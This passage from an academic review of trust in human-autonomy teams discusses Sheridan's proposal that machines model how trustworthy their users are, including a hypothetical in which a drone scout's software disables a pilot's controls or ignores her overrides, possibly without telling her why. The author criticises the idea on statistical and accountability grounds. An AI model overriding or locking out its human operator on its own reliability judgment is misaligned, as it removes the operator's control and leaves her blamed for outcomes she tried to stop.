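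The proposal also has a methodological problem, because researchers can't show that something is unique to human-autonomy teams without comparing them with human teams. They therefore still need the older theories. Some of what they find will probably apply to both kinds of team, as the importance of competence seems to. Human-autonomy teams also vary so much that there may be no single theory that fits them all.

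### When the machine decides how far to trust the person

A theory of these teams would also need to cover machines' trust in people. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, suggests that machines will come to model how trustworthy their users are. By "trust" he means only a database of past dealings with a person and rules for predicting what she will do. The machine might store conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a particular pilot will cancel a search if she is short of fuel.

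The machine could use them to help her, for example by suggesting the display that she reads fastest. It could also restrict her. Sheridan mentions disabling some controls to simplify her task or prevent damage. He leaves open whether the machine should tell her why, though he notes that people generally prefer to know.

Sheridan represents the relationship between people and computers as a game in which each side's payoff depends on what both do. Sometimes they gain most by trusting each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each does better by cheating a partner who cooperates, and he hopes designers can help people and computers avoid this situation. His paper is conceptual and has no data. It also differs from the other models because he expects trust in intelligent machines to become more and more like trust in people.

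The idea has a practical problem that he doesn't discuss. Suppose the scout has recorded ten overrides by the pilot, three of them mistaken. With so few cases, her true rate of mistaken overrides could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the software therefore ignores her next override, it will learn less about whether she would have been right, and its low estimate of her reliability could last indefinitely.

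Letting the software decide whether the pilot is reliable enough to control the scout would also undermine the handler model. Wood holds the pilot responsible because she can control the scout. If the software can deny her that control, she may still get the blame for a flight she tried to stop.
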